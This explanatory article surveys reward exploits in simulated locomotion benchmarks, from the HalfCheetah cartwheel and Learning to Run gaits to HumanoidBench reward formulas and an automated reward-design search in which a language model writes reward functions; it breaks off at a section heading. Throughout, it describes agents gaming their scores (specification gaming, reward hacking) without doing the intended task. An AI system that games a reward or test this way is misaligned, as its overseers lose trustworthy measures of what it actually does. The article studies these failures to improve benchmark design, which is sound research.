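# Exploits Found in Newer Simulated Locomotion Benchmarks

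## How a simulated walker earns its score, and what newer benchmarks changed

Simulated locomotion benchmarks are standard tests for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The program controls a virtual body, such as a flat two-legged figure, a four-legged robot or a human skeleton with muscles, and earns points for walking, running or crawling. Researchers use the scores to compare learning algorithms, and roboticists use the same kind of simulation to train controllers for real machines. But the points are only a stand-in for good movement, and programs have repeatedly earned them without moving as the designers intended. The first widely used tasks were easy to exploit this way. Later tasks have more realistic bodies and more elaborate scoring, but programs have exploited some of those too.

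### The score of one walk

Every such task runs on a physics engine, a program that calculates how rigid parts and the joints between them move when forces act on them. *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (Kaup, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) ranked MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) as the most popular by citation count. Contact is difficult to simulate because at each instant the engine has to detect which shapes touch, then work out the forces that stop a foot from sinking into the floor or sliding too freely along it. The part of the engine that does this, the contact model, is an approximation with adjustable parameters.

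The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of test tasks, describes a typical walker, a torso on two legs with seven body parts and six hinges. In versions 2 to 4, the feet had mismatched friction values, 1.9 on the left and 0.9 on the right. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the policy, the learned rule that turns what the agent senses into motor commands, receives 17 numbers for the walker's height, angles and velocities. It returns six torques, each between −1 and 1. The engine then advances the body by four internal steps of 0.002 seconds, and the task's code issues a reward. An episode repeats this cycle for at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. A termination condition ends it sooner if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or the torso tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees.

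The reward for each step is

reward = 1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

where v is forward speed in metres per second and the a's are the six torques. The 1 is the survival bonus, a fixed payment for each step in which the body has not fallen. The last part is the control cost, an example of a penalty term: a negative reward for something unwanted. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and researchers usually report the return as the benchmark score. Since people often train on rewards of their own devising, it helps to have a name for the function that ships with the benchmark and sets the official score. That is the reference reward.

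Suppose the walker moves at a steady 3 metres per second and uses half torque at every hinge. The six squares add up to 1.5, so the control cost is 0.0015 and each step earns 3.9985. A full eight-second episode covers 24 metres and returns 3,998.5 points, with 3,000 for speed and 1,000 for staying up, minus 1.5 for the control cost. Using full torque on all six motors at every step would subtract only 6 points. A walker that stands still for the whole episode gets about 1,000. The formula contains no term for feet, legs or gait, so any motion that carries the torso forward at an allowed height and tilt earns the same.

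The relative weights of the reward terms vary between tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* gives a survival bonus of 5 per step and multiplies speed by 1.25, so a motionless humanoid earns close to 5,000 points if it stays up for the full episode. The task also penalizes large contact forces, but in version 4 a bug kept that penalty at zero.

### The older Gym tasks

These tasks came out in 2016 with a library called Gym, and hundreds of papers have used them. Their body models go back to about 2012, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* calls them "not realistic relative to actual robot systems". The best-known exploit comes from HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, its reward has no survival bonus and its episodes never terminate early, so an episode continues even if the cheetah flips over.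 In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned the settings of an existing learning algorithm and found that some agents cartwheeled instead of running. Fast running returned around 10,000 points, while the five best cartwheelers averaged about 50,000. Under the standard formula, that is roughly 50 metres per second, and some runs went so fast that the numbers overflowed and the simulation broke.

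HalfCheetah has had several patches, which are changes to a reward, rule or simulator that close a known exploit. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) noted that the cheetah tended to turn upside down as its speed rose, so the experimenters gave more weight to its tilt and ended the run if it tilted past a quarter turn. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) still uses the task, with a penalty of three times the squared pitch angle, so an upside-down torso loses about 30 points per step, three times what running at 10 metres per second earns. Four of the people behind the cartwheel result wanted more than patches. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that relying on this one set of tasks had left the field's progress open to gaming, and called for a new generation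 of simulators and tasks.

### Four upgrades

The newer benchmarks changed four things, each of which affects a particular kind of cheat. Preventing cheating was seldom the only motive, since biomechanics and robotics researchers had their own reasons to want realistic bodies.

Some benchmarks replaced the motors with musculoskeletal models, in which simulated muscles move a skeleton by pulling on its tendons. *MSK-Bench* (2026) traces their development from early running and prosthetics challenges in OpenSim, a biomechanics simulator, to MyoSuite, a library of muscle-driven bodies that runs on MuJoCo. These bodies are hard to control. The MyoLeg model in *KINESIS* (2025) has 80 muscle-tendon units when only the legs are active and 290 when the back is too. Muscles make it harder to cheat with superhuman force, because they can only pull and their strength is limited. A simulated motor can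 reverse a knee at full torque in an instant, and *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) points out that high torque limits tend to produce unnatural movement. Muscle models are still simplified, however, and *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026) treats tendons as infinitely stiff. Anatomy also restricts only how a body produces force, so the behavior that scores well still depends on the reward.

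Other benchmarks replaced the invented bodies with models of real robots. *HumanoidBench* (2024) puts the Unitree H1 humanoid through 27 tasks. Modeling a real robot is meant to prevent motion that works only because of errors in the simulator, and the final check is to run the policy on the robot itself. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged ANYmal in simulation and then ran the policy on the hardware. During training they varied the floor's friction between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensors and shoved each robot every ten seconds, so a gait that depended on one exact friction value would have scored lower. Most people who use a simulated benchmark never test on hardware, and avoiding that expense is much of the reason to have one.

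The ANYmal work also relied on GPU-parallel simulation, running thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that holds tens of thousands of environments on a single chip. Rudin and colleagues used 4,096 copies and finished training in under 20 minutes, which by their settings amounts to about 34 days of simulated walking. This helps research, and presumably also helps find loopholes, because a rare stumble that earns reward is much more likely to turn up in 34 days than in an hour.

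The reward itself also grew. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms, each multiplied by a weight and by the length of the time step:

| Term | Weight | What it favours or makes costly |
|---|---|---|
| Match to commanded velocity | 1 | Favours going where the command points, at the right speed |
| Match to commanded turning rate | 0.5 | Favours turning as commanded |
| Vertical speed of the body | 4 | Makes bouncing costly |
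| Roll and pitch rates | 0.05 | Makes rocking and tumbling costly |
| Joint speed and acceleration | 0.001 | Makes violent limb motion costly |
| Joint torque | 0.00002 | Makes brute force costly |
| Change in commands | 0.25 | Makes jerky control costly |
| Collisions | 0.001 | Makes knocking knees and shanks costly |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 2 | Favours long steps over shuffling |

The top row matters most for the old cartwheel. Walker2D and HalfCheetah reward speed without limit, whereas this term rewards matching a command. Its value is proportional to exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in metres per second. An error of 0.5 leaves 37% of the reward and an error of 1 leaves about 2%, so a cheetah rolling along at 50 metres per second would get almost no reward for its speed. Most of the remaining terms encourage smoother, more natural movement, and the one for long steps is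 included because the result looks better. The list has kept growing, and mujocolab's documentation offers ready-made penalties for high-frequency jitter, electrical power and joints that pass their soft limits. With enough penalties, the total reward for a step can be negative, and falling over early may then give a higher score.

Besides the penalties, newer benchmarks added terrain that gets harder as the robot improves. Each simulated ANYmal starts in the middle of a square tile eight metres wide. If it gets past the edge, it moves up a level, and the stairs grow from 5 to 20 centimetres over the course of training. If it covers less than half the distance its command requires, it moves down. This test, called the curriculum gate, catches policies that loiter, and the terrain itself defeats gaits that suit only a flat floor. However, apart from a reset when the robot's body touches the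 ground, the gate checks only how far the robot travels, not how it moves.

Success thresholds address a different weakness, which is that a return of 3,998 means little by itself. A threshold marks the point at which a task counts as solved, so an agent can't appear successful by collecting partial credit, for example by standing still for the survival bonus. The Gym tasks gained reward thresholds as early as version 1. *SimBa* (2024), a study of network design, divides every HumanoidBench score by the target that the benchmark's creators set for the task. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) gives each of its nine tasks for the Unitree G1 humanoid a yes-or-no success condition. A threshold on the return uses the same rewards, so an exploit that inflates the return will clear the threshold as well. A separate yes-or-no condition gives more protection because an exploit must also pass a second test.

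### What counts as an exploit

In simulated locomotion, an exploit is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend and would not accept. It is a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying a stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward, people also call it reward hacking.

Agents get stuck in poor behavior much more often than they hack their reward, according to Irpan's (2018) blog post on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. The post shows a HalfCheetah that shuffles forward on its back. This scores less than running would, so it is a failure to learn, not an exploit. Irpan guesses that the agent fell forward early in training, discovered that a backflip earned slightly more reward, and then found it easier to carry on upside down than to get up.

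An exploit can be hard to distinguish from a failure to learn. Reda and colleagues trained a walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and at 5 it balanced and never stepped forward. They describe this as the algorithm exploiting the bonus. But if the bonus in the Walker2D formula above were raised to 5, standing still would return about 5,000 and walking at 3 metres per second about 8,000. The motionless walker therefore failed to learn the higher-scoring behaviour, though the reward encourages that failure.

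Overfitting to fixed test conditions is a different problem from the cartwheel, which is unacceptable even under those conditions. Reda and colleagues also trained walkers that began every episode in almost the same pose, and these returned 2,459 on average. When started from poses across the full range of their joints, the same policies returned less than 10, while policies trained on that wide range returned 585. A designer would probably accept the first group's gait, but those walkers cannot start it from other poses.

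Some movement is merely ugly. Rudin and colleagues report that their policies often dragged a leg or carried the body unreasonably high or low until the researchers adjusted the reward weights. A robot that drags a leg can still go where it is commanded to go. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the benchmark is for. It may be fine for a robot that has to climb stairs, but not for a test of humanlike motion. Because the reward cannot determine whether such movement is acceptable, some researchers ask human viewers to rate its naturalness, meaning whether the body did the task the way a person would expect.

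### Grades of evidence

The best evidence for an exploit comes from a designed study, in which researchers vary one thing, repeat the runs and measure the result. The survival-bonus experiment is one such study, with ten training runs for each setting. Evidence is weaker when researchers report a behaviour they saw in their own work but give no numbers for it. The dragging leg is an example, because "often" could mean a third of the runs or nearly all of them. The evidence for the cartwheel is stronger than that but weaker than a designed study, because Zhang and colleagues measured the returns but found the behaviour by accident while studying something else.

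Anecdotes are the weakest grade of evidence, and they vary in quality. Irpan repeats several stories about badly defined rewards and admits that all of them are second-hand, with no video. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered more reliable accounts for *AI Finds A Way*. Of the 26 they collected from across machine learning, 16 were newly told by the scientists involved, and they went back to some of the other researchers for details. The collection is decent evidence that the events happened, but it doesn't show how often such things happen, because it includes only surprises and leaves out the runs where the robot simply walked.

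## Muscle-driven runners: Learning to Run and the MyoChallenge

The first large public trial of muscle-driven runners was Learning to Run, a 2017 contest that attracted 442 teams. It was an official competition of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Each team had to make a simulated skeleton run as far as possible in ten seconds over a course with obstacles. In *Learning to Run challenge*, the organisers (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) noted that earlier simulated humanoids had learned unrealistic movement, possibly because motors drove their joints, and conjectured that muscles would give more realistic results.

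### A skeleton scored on distance

OpenSim simulated the skeleton, which could move only forwards, backwards, up and down. Nine muscles pulled on each leg. Every hundredth of a second, the policy received 41 numbers describing the body and the next obstacle, and it returned 18 muscle signals between 0 and 1. A simulated muscle's activation builds up gradually, and its force also depends on its length and how fast that length is changing. Springs at the hip, knee and ankle stood in for ligaments, pushing back when a joint bent or straightened too far. The obstacles were soft balls fixed to the ground, and the organisers also weakened a muscle that swings the leg forward.

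The official score was

score = X(T) − λ ∫ √L(t) dt

where X(T) is the distance in metres that the pelvis has covered when the run ends at time T. L(t) is the sum of the squared ligament forces at time t, so the integral adds up the ligament force over the whole run. The constant λ sets the price of that force. The run ended after ten seconds, or earlier if the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres. A fall brought no further deduction, so a skeleton that fell kept the metres it had already covered.

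The ligament penalty was meant to discourage movement that would injure a real joint. However, Kidziński and colleagues acknowledge that an initial mistake left its weight, λ, at 0.0000001, much lower than they had planned. If the ligaments had produced 9,594 newtons, the maximum force of the model's strongest muscle, for all ten seconds, the penalty would have been about one centimetre, while the best runners covered more than 40 metres. In practice the contest scored distance alone, and a runner could press a joint against its limit with almost no effect on the score.

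The organisers expected people to cheat by making the skeleton replay recorded or engineered motion, so they tested the entries on obstacle layouts that the teams had never seen. This stops a team from memorising a course, but it doesn't prevent a strange gait that works on every course.

### Odd gaits that mostly lost distance

Eight teams described their methods in *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018), and several mentioned odd behaviour they had seen, mostly in passing and without counts.

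The best-known example involves the obstacles. The fourth-placed team, IMCL, expected its agent to avoid the balls, but reported that it began to step on a large one deliberately and use it as a stepping stone. The team called this an exploitation of the environment. If so, the agent was exploiting the official score, since the team describes no reward of its own beyond rescaling. But the agent had not mastered the trick when training ended, and nobody measured whether it gained any distance. The organisers may not have objected either, since they had added the balls to create uneven terrain, and people do step on things when the ground is uneven.

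Other oddities were failures to learn. In early experiments by the sixth-placed team, deepsense.ai, the skeleton jumped like a kangaroo with both legs together. The team suspected that its algorithm was trying too few kinds of movement, so it made each muscle command last several time steps. This produced the team's first proper two-legged walkers. One of them, with commands lasting four time steps, walked slowly but steadily and scored about 20 points. Later agents walked or ran without bending one of their legs. The official score has no term for knees, so there was no penalty for this, but nothing suggests that a stiff leg earned extra distance. The team added a training reward for keeping the knee angle within a set range, and after that the gait improved and the agents learned faster.

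The third-placed team, reason8.ai, had a similar problem. In some runs only one leg's muscles were active and the other leg just followed. The skeleton is symmetrical, so the team copied each recorded movement with left and right swapped and trained on both versions. The best distance rose from 25.57 to 31.25 metres in a smaller training set-up and from 30.90 to 38.46 in a larger one, a gain of more than a fifth in each. Since training without the mirrored copies scored lower, the lopsided gait looks like a poor solution that the algorithm failed to improve on, not an exploit of the official score.

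The clearest case of a reward backfiring involved one a team had added itself. Adam Stelmaszczyk and Piotr Jarosik, who finished 22nd, gave their agents 0.01 for every time step survived, partly to help them take a first step. In one run with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a policy and shifts it toward the ones that score better, the skeleton stood motionless for 1,000 steps and scored around 10, all from the survival reward. Under the official rules it would have scored about zero, because it went nowhere. The team got its best result with another of the three algorithms it tried, and its final entry ran 18.63 metres.

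### What the 2017 patches did

Besides the knee reward, the deepsense.ai team tried an explicit penalty for falling over. This produced what the team called an "ultra-cautious agent", which avoided falls and finished every episode but ran much more slowly on average. The contest scored distance, so running slowly lost metres, as falling had.

The official fall rule worked better, because a runner that fell lost only the distance it had yet to cover. The rule mattered most in the second round. In the first round, the only obstacles were three balls near the start, which the skeleton reached before it had picked up much speed. The final course had ten balls, and the skeleton had to cross many of them at a full run. The IMCL team wrote that the second round demanded much steadier obstacle crossing because a fall ended the episode. Kidziński and colleagues give the fall rule for the contest as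 a whole, so the course had probably changed more than the rule. To leave more room for error, IMCL made the balls look slightly larger to the agent than they were.

The second-placed team, PKU, measured how much staying upright improved the score. Its ordinary agent fell in 25 of 100 test runs and averaged 32.1 metres. In the team's improved version, ten separately trained policies each proposed a muscle command, and ten other networks, trained to predict future reward, picked the best one. Falls dropped to 4 in 100 and the average rose to 39.3 metres, while the best single run hardly changed. The official score therefore rewarded what the organisers wanted in this case, a fast runner that stays on its feet.

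The longer second-round course also made a sensible first-round strategy unsuitable. The deepsense.ai team's best entry in the first round used two agents. A cautious one jumped over the three balls, and then one about 20% faster, trained without obstacles, took over for the rest of the run.

After the contest, the organisers ran the submitted controllers on flat ground and compared their joint angles with those of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The simulated hips swung too far in both directions. The knees were too bent when the foot landed, and they bent most at about 80% of the stride, compared with 65% in the human runners. The overall pattern of pushing off and then lifting the leg still resembled human running, even among the entries in 25th to 47th place. This gives the organisers' conjecture some support, though they had no motor-driven version of the same skeleton for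 comparison.

### Hopping into second place

For 2018 the organisers replaced the race with a walking task. The skeleton could now also move sideways, and a passive prosthesis took the place of its right shin and foot. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe a final round in which the skeleton had to match a requested velocity that changed about three times per run. Each hundredth of a second earned

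10 − (forward speed error)² − (sideways speed error)² − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₁₉²)

where the a's are the activations of the 19 muscles. The last part is an effort term, which the organisers added to keep the movement as natural as possible. A perfect ten-second run earns 10,000 points.

The effort term was too small to affect the score much. It would have subtracted 19 points even if every muscle had been fully active for the whole run. Most of the score came from not falling. If the requested speed stayed at 1.25 metres per second, a skeleton that stood still for ten seconds would score over 8,400 points. The formula also does not account for which way the body faces or which leg does the work.

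The winning team, Firework, found that an agent trained from scratch at low speed might walk sideways like a crab, or drag a leg. The team described these gaits as "nearly indistinguishable in the rewards", but a skeleton using them tended to fall when the requested velocity changed, which helped to separate good gaits from bad ones. To avoid the bad gaits, the team first taught the skeleton to run as fast as it could, at over 4 metres per second, and then lowered the speed in five stages. In a comparison using three runs of each method, this gradual approach scored higher and gave a more natural walk, while training from scratch again produced crab-like walking.

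They did not stop the second-placed team, NNAISENSE, from scoring well with two strange gaits. One policy, which the team named the Dancer, set off forwards, turned around within a few steps and walked backwards for the rest of the run. The other, the Jumper, hopped on the healthy leg for the entire run and held up the prosthesis for balance. In the team's own tests the Dancer averaged 9,954.5 points and the Jumper 9,949.0, both above the 9,947 that the third-placed team scored in the contest. The Jumper lost slightly fewer points to the effort term than the Dancer did, 5.8 compared with 6.9.

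The Jumper is the closest these contests came to a real exploit of an official score. The organisers wanted to learn how people might adapt to a prosthesis, and a skeleton that hardly uses one is little help with that. But the rules never required the skeleton to walk on both legs, and the organisers gave the team second place. The NNAISENSE team blamed the reward, noting that people get no reward for keeping a constant speed. It is hard to say how common such gaits were, because the team began with 50 training runs and continued only two, chosen partly for their high scores and partly because they looked different from each other.

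OpenSim also let one leg pass through the other, and the third-placed team noticed early on that its agent sometimes crossed its legs. The team assumed that this would make the policy worse, and added a penalty to its training reward. The penalty uses a product of three directions, from the pelvis to the head, the left toe and the prosthetic foot. The sign of this product flips when the feet swap sides, and the agent loses reward whenever the sign is wrong. The team considered the problem solved, but did not report whether crossed legs had ever raised the official score.

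### Side-stepping in 2019

The organisers revised the reward again for the 2019 contest, Learn to Move: Walk Around, to encourage more natural behaviour. They also restored the skeleton's second leg. The skeleton now had 22 muscles and had to walk to a target and stand there. *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation* (Song, Kidziński and colleagues, 2021) reports that 323 teams took part and that the top three each averaged more than 1,300 of a possible 1,500 points.

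The winner's skeleton turned to face the target and then walked towards it with a fairly natural gait, though older, hand-designed controllers had come closer to human walking. The skeletons of the second and third teams drifted towards the target, often with side steps. At least some of the top teams had added a training penalty for crossing the feet. Song and colleagues suspect that the unnatural gaits were local optima, because natural walking is more efficient and more agile. If they are right, the side-stepping teams scored well despite their gait.

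Documented exploits from the 2018 and 2019 contests are few and mild, and none raised the score on the scale of the HalfCheetah cartwheel. One reason is probably that both contests rewarded matching a requested speed, so a skeleton gained nothing by exceeding that speed. Another may be that the published accounts come mostly from the leading teams, who had little reason to write up every odd agent they discarded.

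### Effort and joint pain

The effort term in the 2018 contest could barely affect the score. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, made effort count for much more, and found that they then needed a second term to control its side effects. Their reward for walking is

reward = velocity − effort − pain

The velocity part reaches its maximum of 1 at 1.2 metres per second, a normal walking pace, and stays there at higher speeds. The effort part sums three penalties: the cube of muscle activity, abrupt changes in the signals to the muscles, and the number of muscles working above 15% of their capacity. A heavy effort penalty from the start made learning collapse, because an agent that cannot yet walk has to use its muscles to learn how. So the program raises the weight on muscle activity only while the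 agent is walking well, and lowers it again when performance drops.

The pain term penalizes torque that pushes a joint past its limit and force on either foot above 1.2 times body weight, both of which would hurt a person. Both penalties stay close to zero in ordinary walking, so the term should not bias a natural gait.

Without it, the skeleton could save effort by locking its knees. It bent them far backwards and rested its weight on the joint limits, which kept the leg straight with very little muscle activity. A simulated joint limit never tires or gets damaged, and the force it supplies does not count as effort. The effort term, which was meant to make walking more natural, therefore rewarded resting on the joint limits, and the researchers had to prevent that too. The faulty ligament penalty of 2017 should have served much the same purpose. Nobody has shown that its weakness caused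 the stiff legs that deepsense.ai saw, and the 2017 score did not penalize muscle effort, so that skeleton had less to gain from locking its knees.

Schumacher and colleagues don't report how often the knees locked. When they removed parts of the reward, the match with human walking was worst for the agent rewarded only for velocity. That agent had neither the effort penalty nor the pain penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pain penalty. Only the full reward produced both a close match with human walking and low muscle activity.

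Even then, the simulated strides only partly matched human data. In the most human-like policies the researchers found, 67% of the stride stayed within the normal human range for a two-dimensional model with 18 muscles, and 73% did for a three-dimensional model with 22. For the two most detailed models, with 90 and 80 muscles, the share fell to 50% and 43%. The researchers had also used human data to choose the weights of the cost terms, though not during training itself.

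For the running tests, the researchers rewarded speed without a ceiling and dropped the effort penalty. The agents often crossed their legs and knocked them together, so they hopped instead of running. The legs could collide in this simulator, unlike in the 2018 contest, where they passed through each other. With an added penalty for collisions between body parts, the four models reached top speeds of 5.0 to 6.5 metres per second. The researchers had found that penalising contact between the limbs did not help with walking. They did not publish the hopping agents' speed, so it is impossible to tell whether hopping earned more reward than running or was just easier to learn.

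Muscle-driven agents can also game their training objective without affecting a benchmark score. *Exciting Action* (Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues, 2024) trained a humanoid with 92 muscles to imitate recordings of a man walking and running. The training objective included an entropy bonus, a common reward for random commands that encourages the agent to keep trying new movements. The simulator accepts muscle signals only within a fixed range and clips anything outside it to the nearest limit. In early tests, the policy learned to centre its random signals far outside this range. The signals still varied enough to earn the bonus, but clipping left most muscles either fully on or fully off, so the agent explored less.

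Here the evidence is better, because Geiß and colleagues tracked the signals during training and ran each set-up 15 times. One remedy penalised signals in proportion to the square of their distance outside the range. Another changed the objective to pull the average signal back towards the middle. Both improved walking by about the same amount, and the second raised the running score by 200 points out of a possible 1,000. On-off muscle control is not a cheat in itself, since the NNAISENSE team imposed it on purpose in 2018 to make learning easier. The humanoid with the flawed bonus also still walked reasonably well.

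### The MyoChallenge

Since 2022 the main series of contests for muscle-driven models has been the MyoChallenge, which the developers of MyoSuite run at NeurIPS. The first edition covered hand movements. The 2023 edition added a leg task, a game of chase-tag, and in 2024 the task was to walk over varied terrain with a prosthetic leg. The 2025 edition had a soccer penalty kick, with 290 muscles in the legs and trunk, and a table-tennis task for an arm and trunk.

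Both 2025 tasks used a yes-or-no test of success instead of a running total of reward. In soccer, the whole ball had to be in the net before time ran out. In table tennis, the paddle had to hit the ball exactly once and send it directly to the opponent's side. Effort counted only in the second phase, and only to separate teams with similar success rates. Ranking success above effort is sensible because the easiest way to save effort is to do nothing. In the first soccer phase, the second-place team used about a quarter of the winner's muscle effort and scored no goals.

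*MyoChallenge 2025* records no agent that passed these tests by a trick. The closest case occurred during training, when LNSGroup, third in table tennis, found that detailed rewards for moving the paddle to the right place could produce contact with the ball but no valid return. Such an agent can do well on the training reward but scores nothing on the official test. The tasks may also have been too hard for agents to find loopholes. When the organisers tried standard learning algorithms on the soccer task, none of the agents even learned to stand upright.

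Only one soccer team, Servette MyoClub, scored any goals. It started from KINESIS, a policy that had already learned to walk by imitating people, and trained it to reach the ball and kick. The team scored on 100% of its attempts in the first phase and 32% in the second. According to the organisers, the player approached the ball slowly and gave it a small kick, which they saw as a gap between meeting a contest's objective and moving like an athlete. This is hard to call an exploit, because a slow penalty still counts as a goal. In the first phase, the goalkeeper never moved and the player had 20 seconds to shoot. The test did not require athletic kicking, so the result is little evidence of whether the policy could do it.

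The fall from 100% to 32% has to do with the second phase, in which the organisers varied conditions that had been fixed or nearly fixed:

| Task | Condition | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | Player's starting point | Fixed | Up to 1 m further from the goal and up to 1 m to either side |
| Soccer | Goalkeeper | Stands still | Moves in 40% of attempts |
| Soccer | Time limit | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
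| Table tennis | Ball's starting point along the table | Within 5 cm | Within 75 cm |
| Table tennis | Ball's starting point across the table | Within 5 cm | Within 1 m |
| Table tennis | Ball's velocity | Fixed | Varies |

The hidden settings for evaluation were harder still in places, with a goalkeeper that moved in 90% of attempts.

In table tennis, the CIAO Group returned 96% of balls in the first phase and came second. In the second phase it returned 1%. Part of the drop must come from the harder task, since the organisers did not guarantee that every ball was returnable, and even the winning team's return rate fell from 100% to 64%. But CIAO's much larger drop suggests that its policy had learned to return one particular ball, which arrived from nearly the same place at the same speed every time.

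That is overfitting rather than an exploit, as with the walkers that could start only from a familiar pose. In the first phase the policy hit the ball once and landed it on the other side, as the organisers wanted, and nobody reports anything wrong with the strokes. The remedy is to train and test on a wider range of balls. Varying the conditions would not necessarily catch an exploit, such as trapping the ball and pushing it over the net if the rules had allowed that. The Jumper of 2018, for example, faced requested velocities that changed at random, and still averaged 9,949 points out of 10,000 by hopping.

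## HumanoidBench: high walking and crawling scores for unnatural movement

The organisers of the 2018 contest gave the Jumper second place without asking anyone to rate its gait. But researchers have compared scores on HumanoidBench, a 2024 benchmark built around a simulated Unitree H1 robot, with what people see on video. Some learned policies scored well on its walking and crawling tasks while flailing. Two scripted policies, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well. The reward formulas largely explain how such movement can score so highly.

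### The walking formula

*HumanoidBench* has 12 locomotion tasks and 15 in which the robot handles objects. By default the robot has two dexterous hands, and the policy sets target positions for 61 joints 50 times a second. Studies of locomotion often remove the hands, which leaves 19 joints to control. A walking or crawling episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The robot can earn at most 1 point per step on either task, so the maximum return is 1,000, and 700 counts as success. In the original experiments, the learning algorithms fell short of the success threshold on most of the 27 tasks.

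Both formulas use a tolerance function from the DeepMind Control Suite, an older set of simulated tasks. The function converts a measurement, such as head height, into a number between 0 and 1. The number is 1 inside a target range and smaller outside it. A setting called the margin is the distance outside the range at which the number has dropped to a preset level, 0.1 by default.

The walking reward multiplies four numbers:

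reward = height × upright × effort × speed

| Factor | Equals 1 when | How it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Height | The head is at least 1.65 m above the ground | Reaches the low level about 0.41 m lower |
| Upright | The torso leans less than about 26 degrees | Reaches the low level only when the torso is upside down |
| Effort | The signals to the motors are zero | Never drops below 0.8 |
| Speed | The robot moves forward at 1 m/s or faster | Reaches the low level at a standstill |

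The episode ends early if the pelvis drops below 0.2 metres, by which point the robot is practically on the ground.

Because the factors multiply, a robot has to satisfy all of them at once. A robot that stands perfectly upright without advancing has height and upright factors of 1, an effort factor between 0.8 and 1, and a speed factor at its low level. If that level is the default of 0.1, the robot earns between 0.08 and 0.1 points per step, or 80 to 100 over a full episode. However, the printed formula doesn't specify the low level, and designers sometimes set it to 0, in which case the standing robot would earn nothing. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, from another library of robot tasks, uses 0 for its control term. The released code may also differ from the printed formula, but standing still should score far below 700. In Walker2D, by comparison,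 a motionless walker gets about 1,000 points and a steady walk gets about 4,000.

The task description specifies a speed close to 1 metre per second, but the speed factor stays at 1 for anything faster. This is less of a problem than in HalfCheetah, because extra speed adds no reward. The bigger gap is that the formula has no term for the feet, the arms or the direction the robot faces. Only the effort factor discourages violent movement, and it reduces the reward by at most a fifth. A robot that drove its motors as hard as it could would still score 800 points if everything else were perfect.

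### The crawling formula

For crawling, most of the terms add up instead of multiplying:

reward = tunnel × (0.1 × effort + 0.25 × height + 0.25 × orientation + 0.4 × speed)

The tunnel factor is 1 while the robot is within a metre of the centre line and 0 otherwise. The height term scores how well the head and the robot's motion sensor each stay between 0.6 and 1 metre above the ground, and uses the lower score. The orientation term compares the pelvis's rotation with a fixed target that is tipped forward by about 82 degrees. The effort and speed terms work as they do in the walking task. Falling doesn't end the episode, so every episode runs for the full 1,000 steps.

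With the addition, a motionless robot that holds the right pose inside the tunnel gets the full 0.5 for height and orientation, another 0.08 to 0.1 for low effort, and 0 to 0.04 for speed, depending on the low level. The total is 0.58 to 0.64 points per step. A robot could collect around 600 points without crawling, and by the same arithmetic it would reach 700 by creeping forward at about a quarter of the target speed.

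Even random commands do fairly well on the crawling task. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they averaged 273 points there, compared with 2.4 on the walking task. A robot that has collapsed in the tunnel is close to the required height, and the wide margins give it partial credit.

### A search that selects for the score

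The evidence about how high-scoring policies move comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a study of automated reward design by Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026). They built a common test bed called BIRD for methods in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it by trial and error, as engineers have long done by hand.

In a typical search, the language model, Claude Opus 5, first reads a description of the task and information about the simulator, but the program withholds the reference reward. The model writes eight candidate reward functions, and the program trains one policy on each for a million time steps. The program then scores the eight policies, keeps the best and reports the results to the model, which writes eight more candidates. After five rounds, the search has trained 40 policies. Some methods keep several candidates instead of one.

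Bhamidipaty and colleagues ran seven of these methods on HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Five ranked the policies by their return under the reference reward. In the other two, Claude judged from video frames how well the robot had completed the task.

None of the policies trained on the reference reward itself, but selection can still favor policies that exploit it. Suppose one candidate reward function produces a careful walk with a return of 500, and another produces a wild forward stagger with a return of 600. A search that ranks by the reference reward keeps the stagger, and the next eight candidates build on the reward function that produced it. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the language model knowing about the loophole. More attempts also increase the chance of finding one. The study ran 93 searches on HumanoidBench with 40 policies each, for a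 total of about 3,700 policies.

Some evidence suggests that these searches do not simply reconstruct the benchmark's formula. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the study measured how far each round's best reward function was from the reference reward. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. The methods still found rewards that trained higher-scoring policies. The study did not repeat this measurement on HumanoidBench, but the model was not given the formula there either, though it may have memorized the public code during training.

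### Ratings of 67 policies

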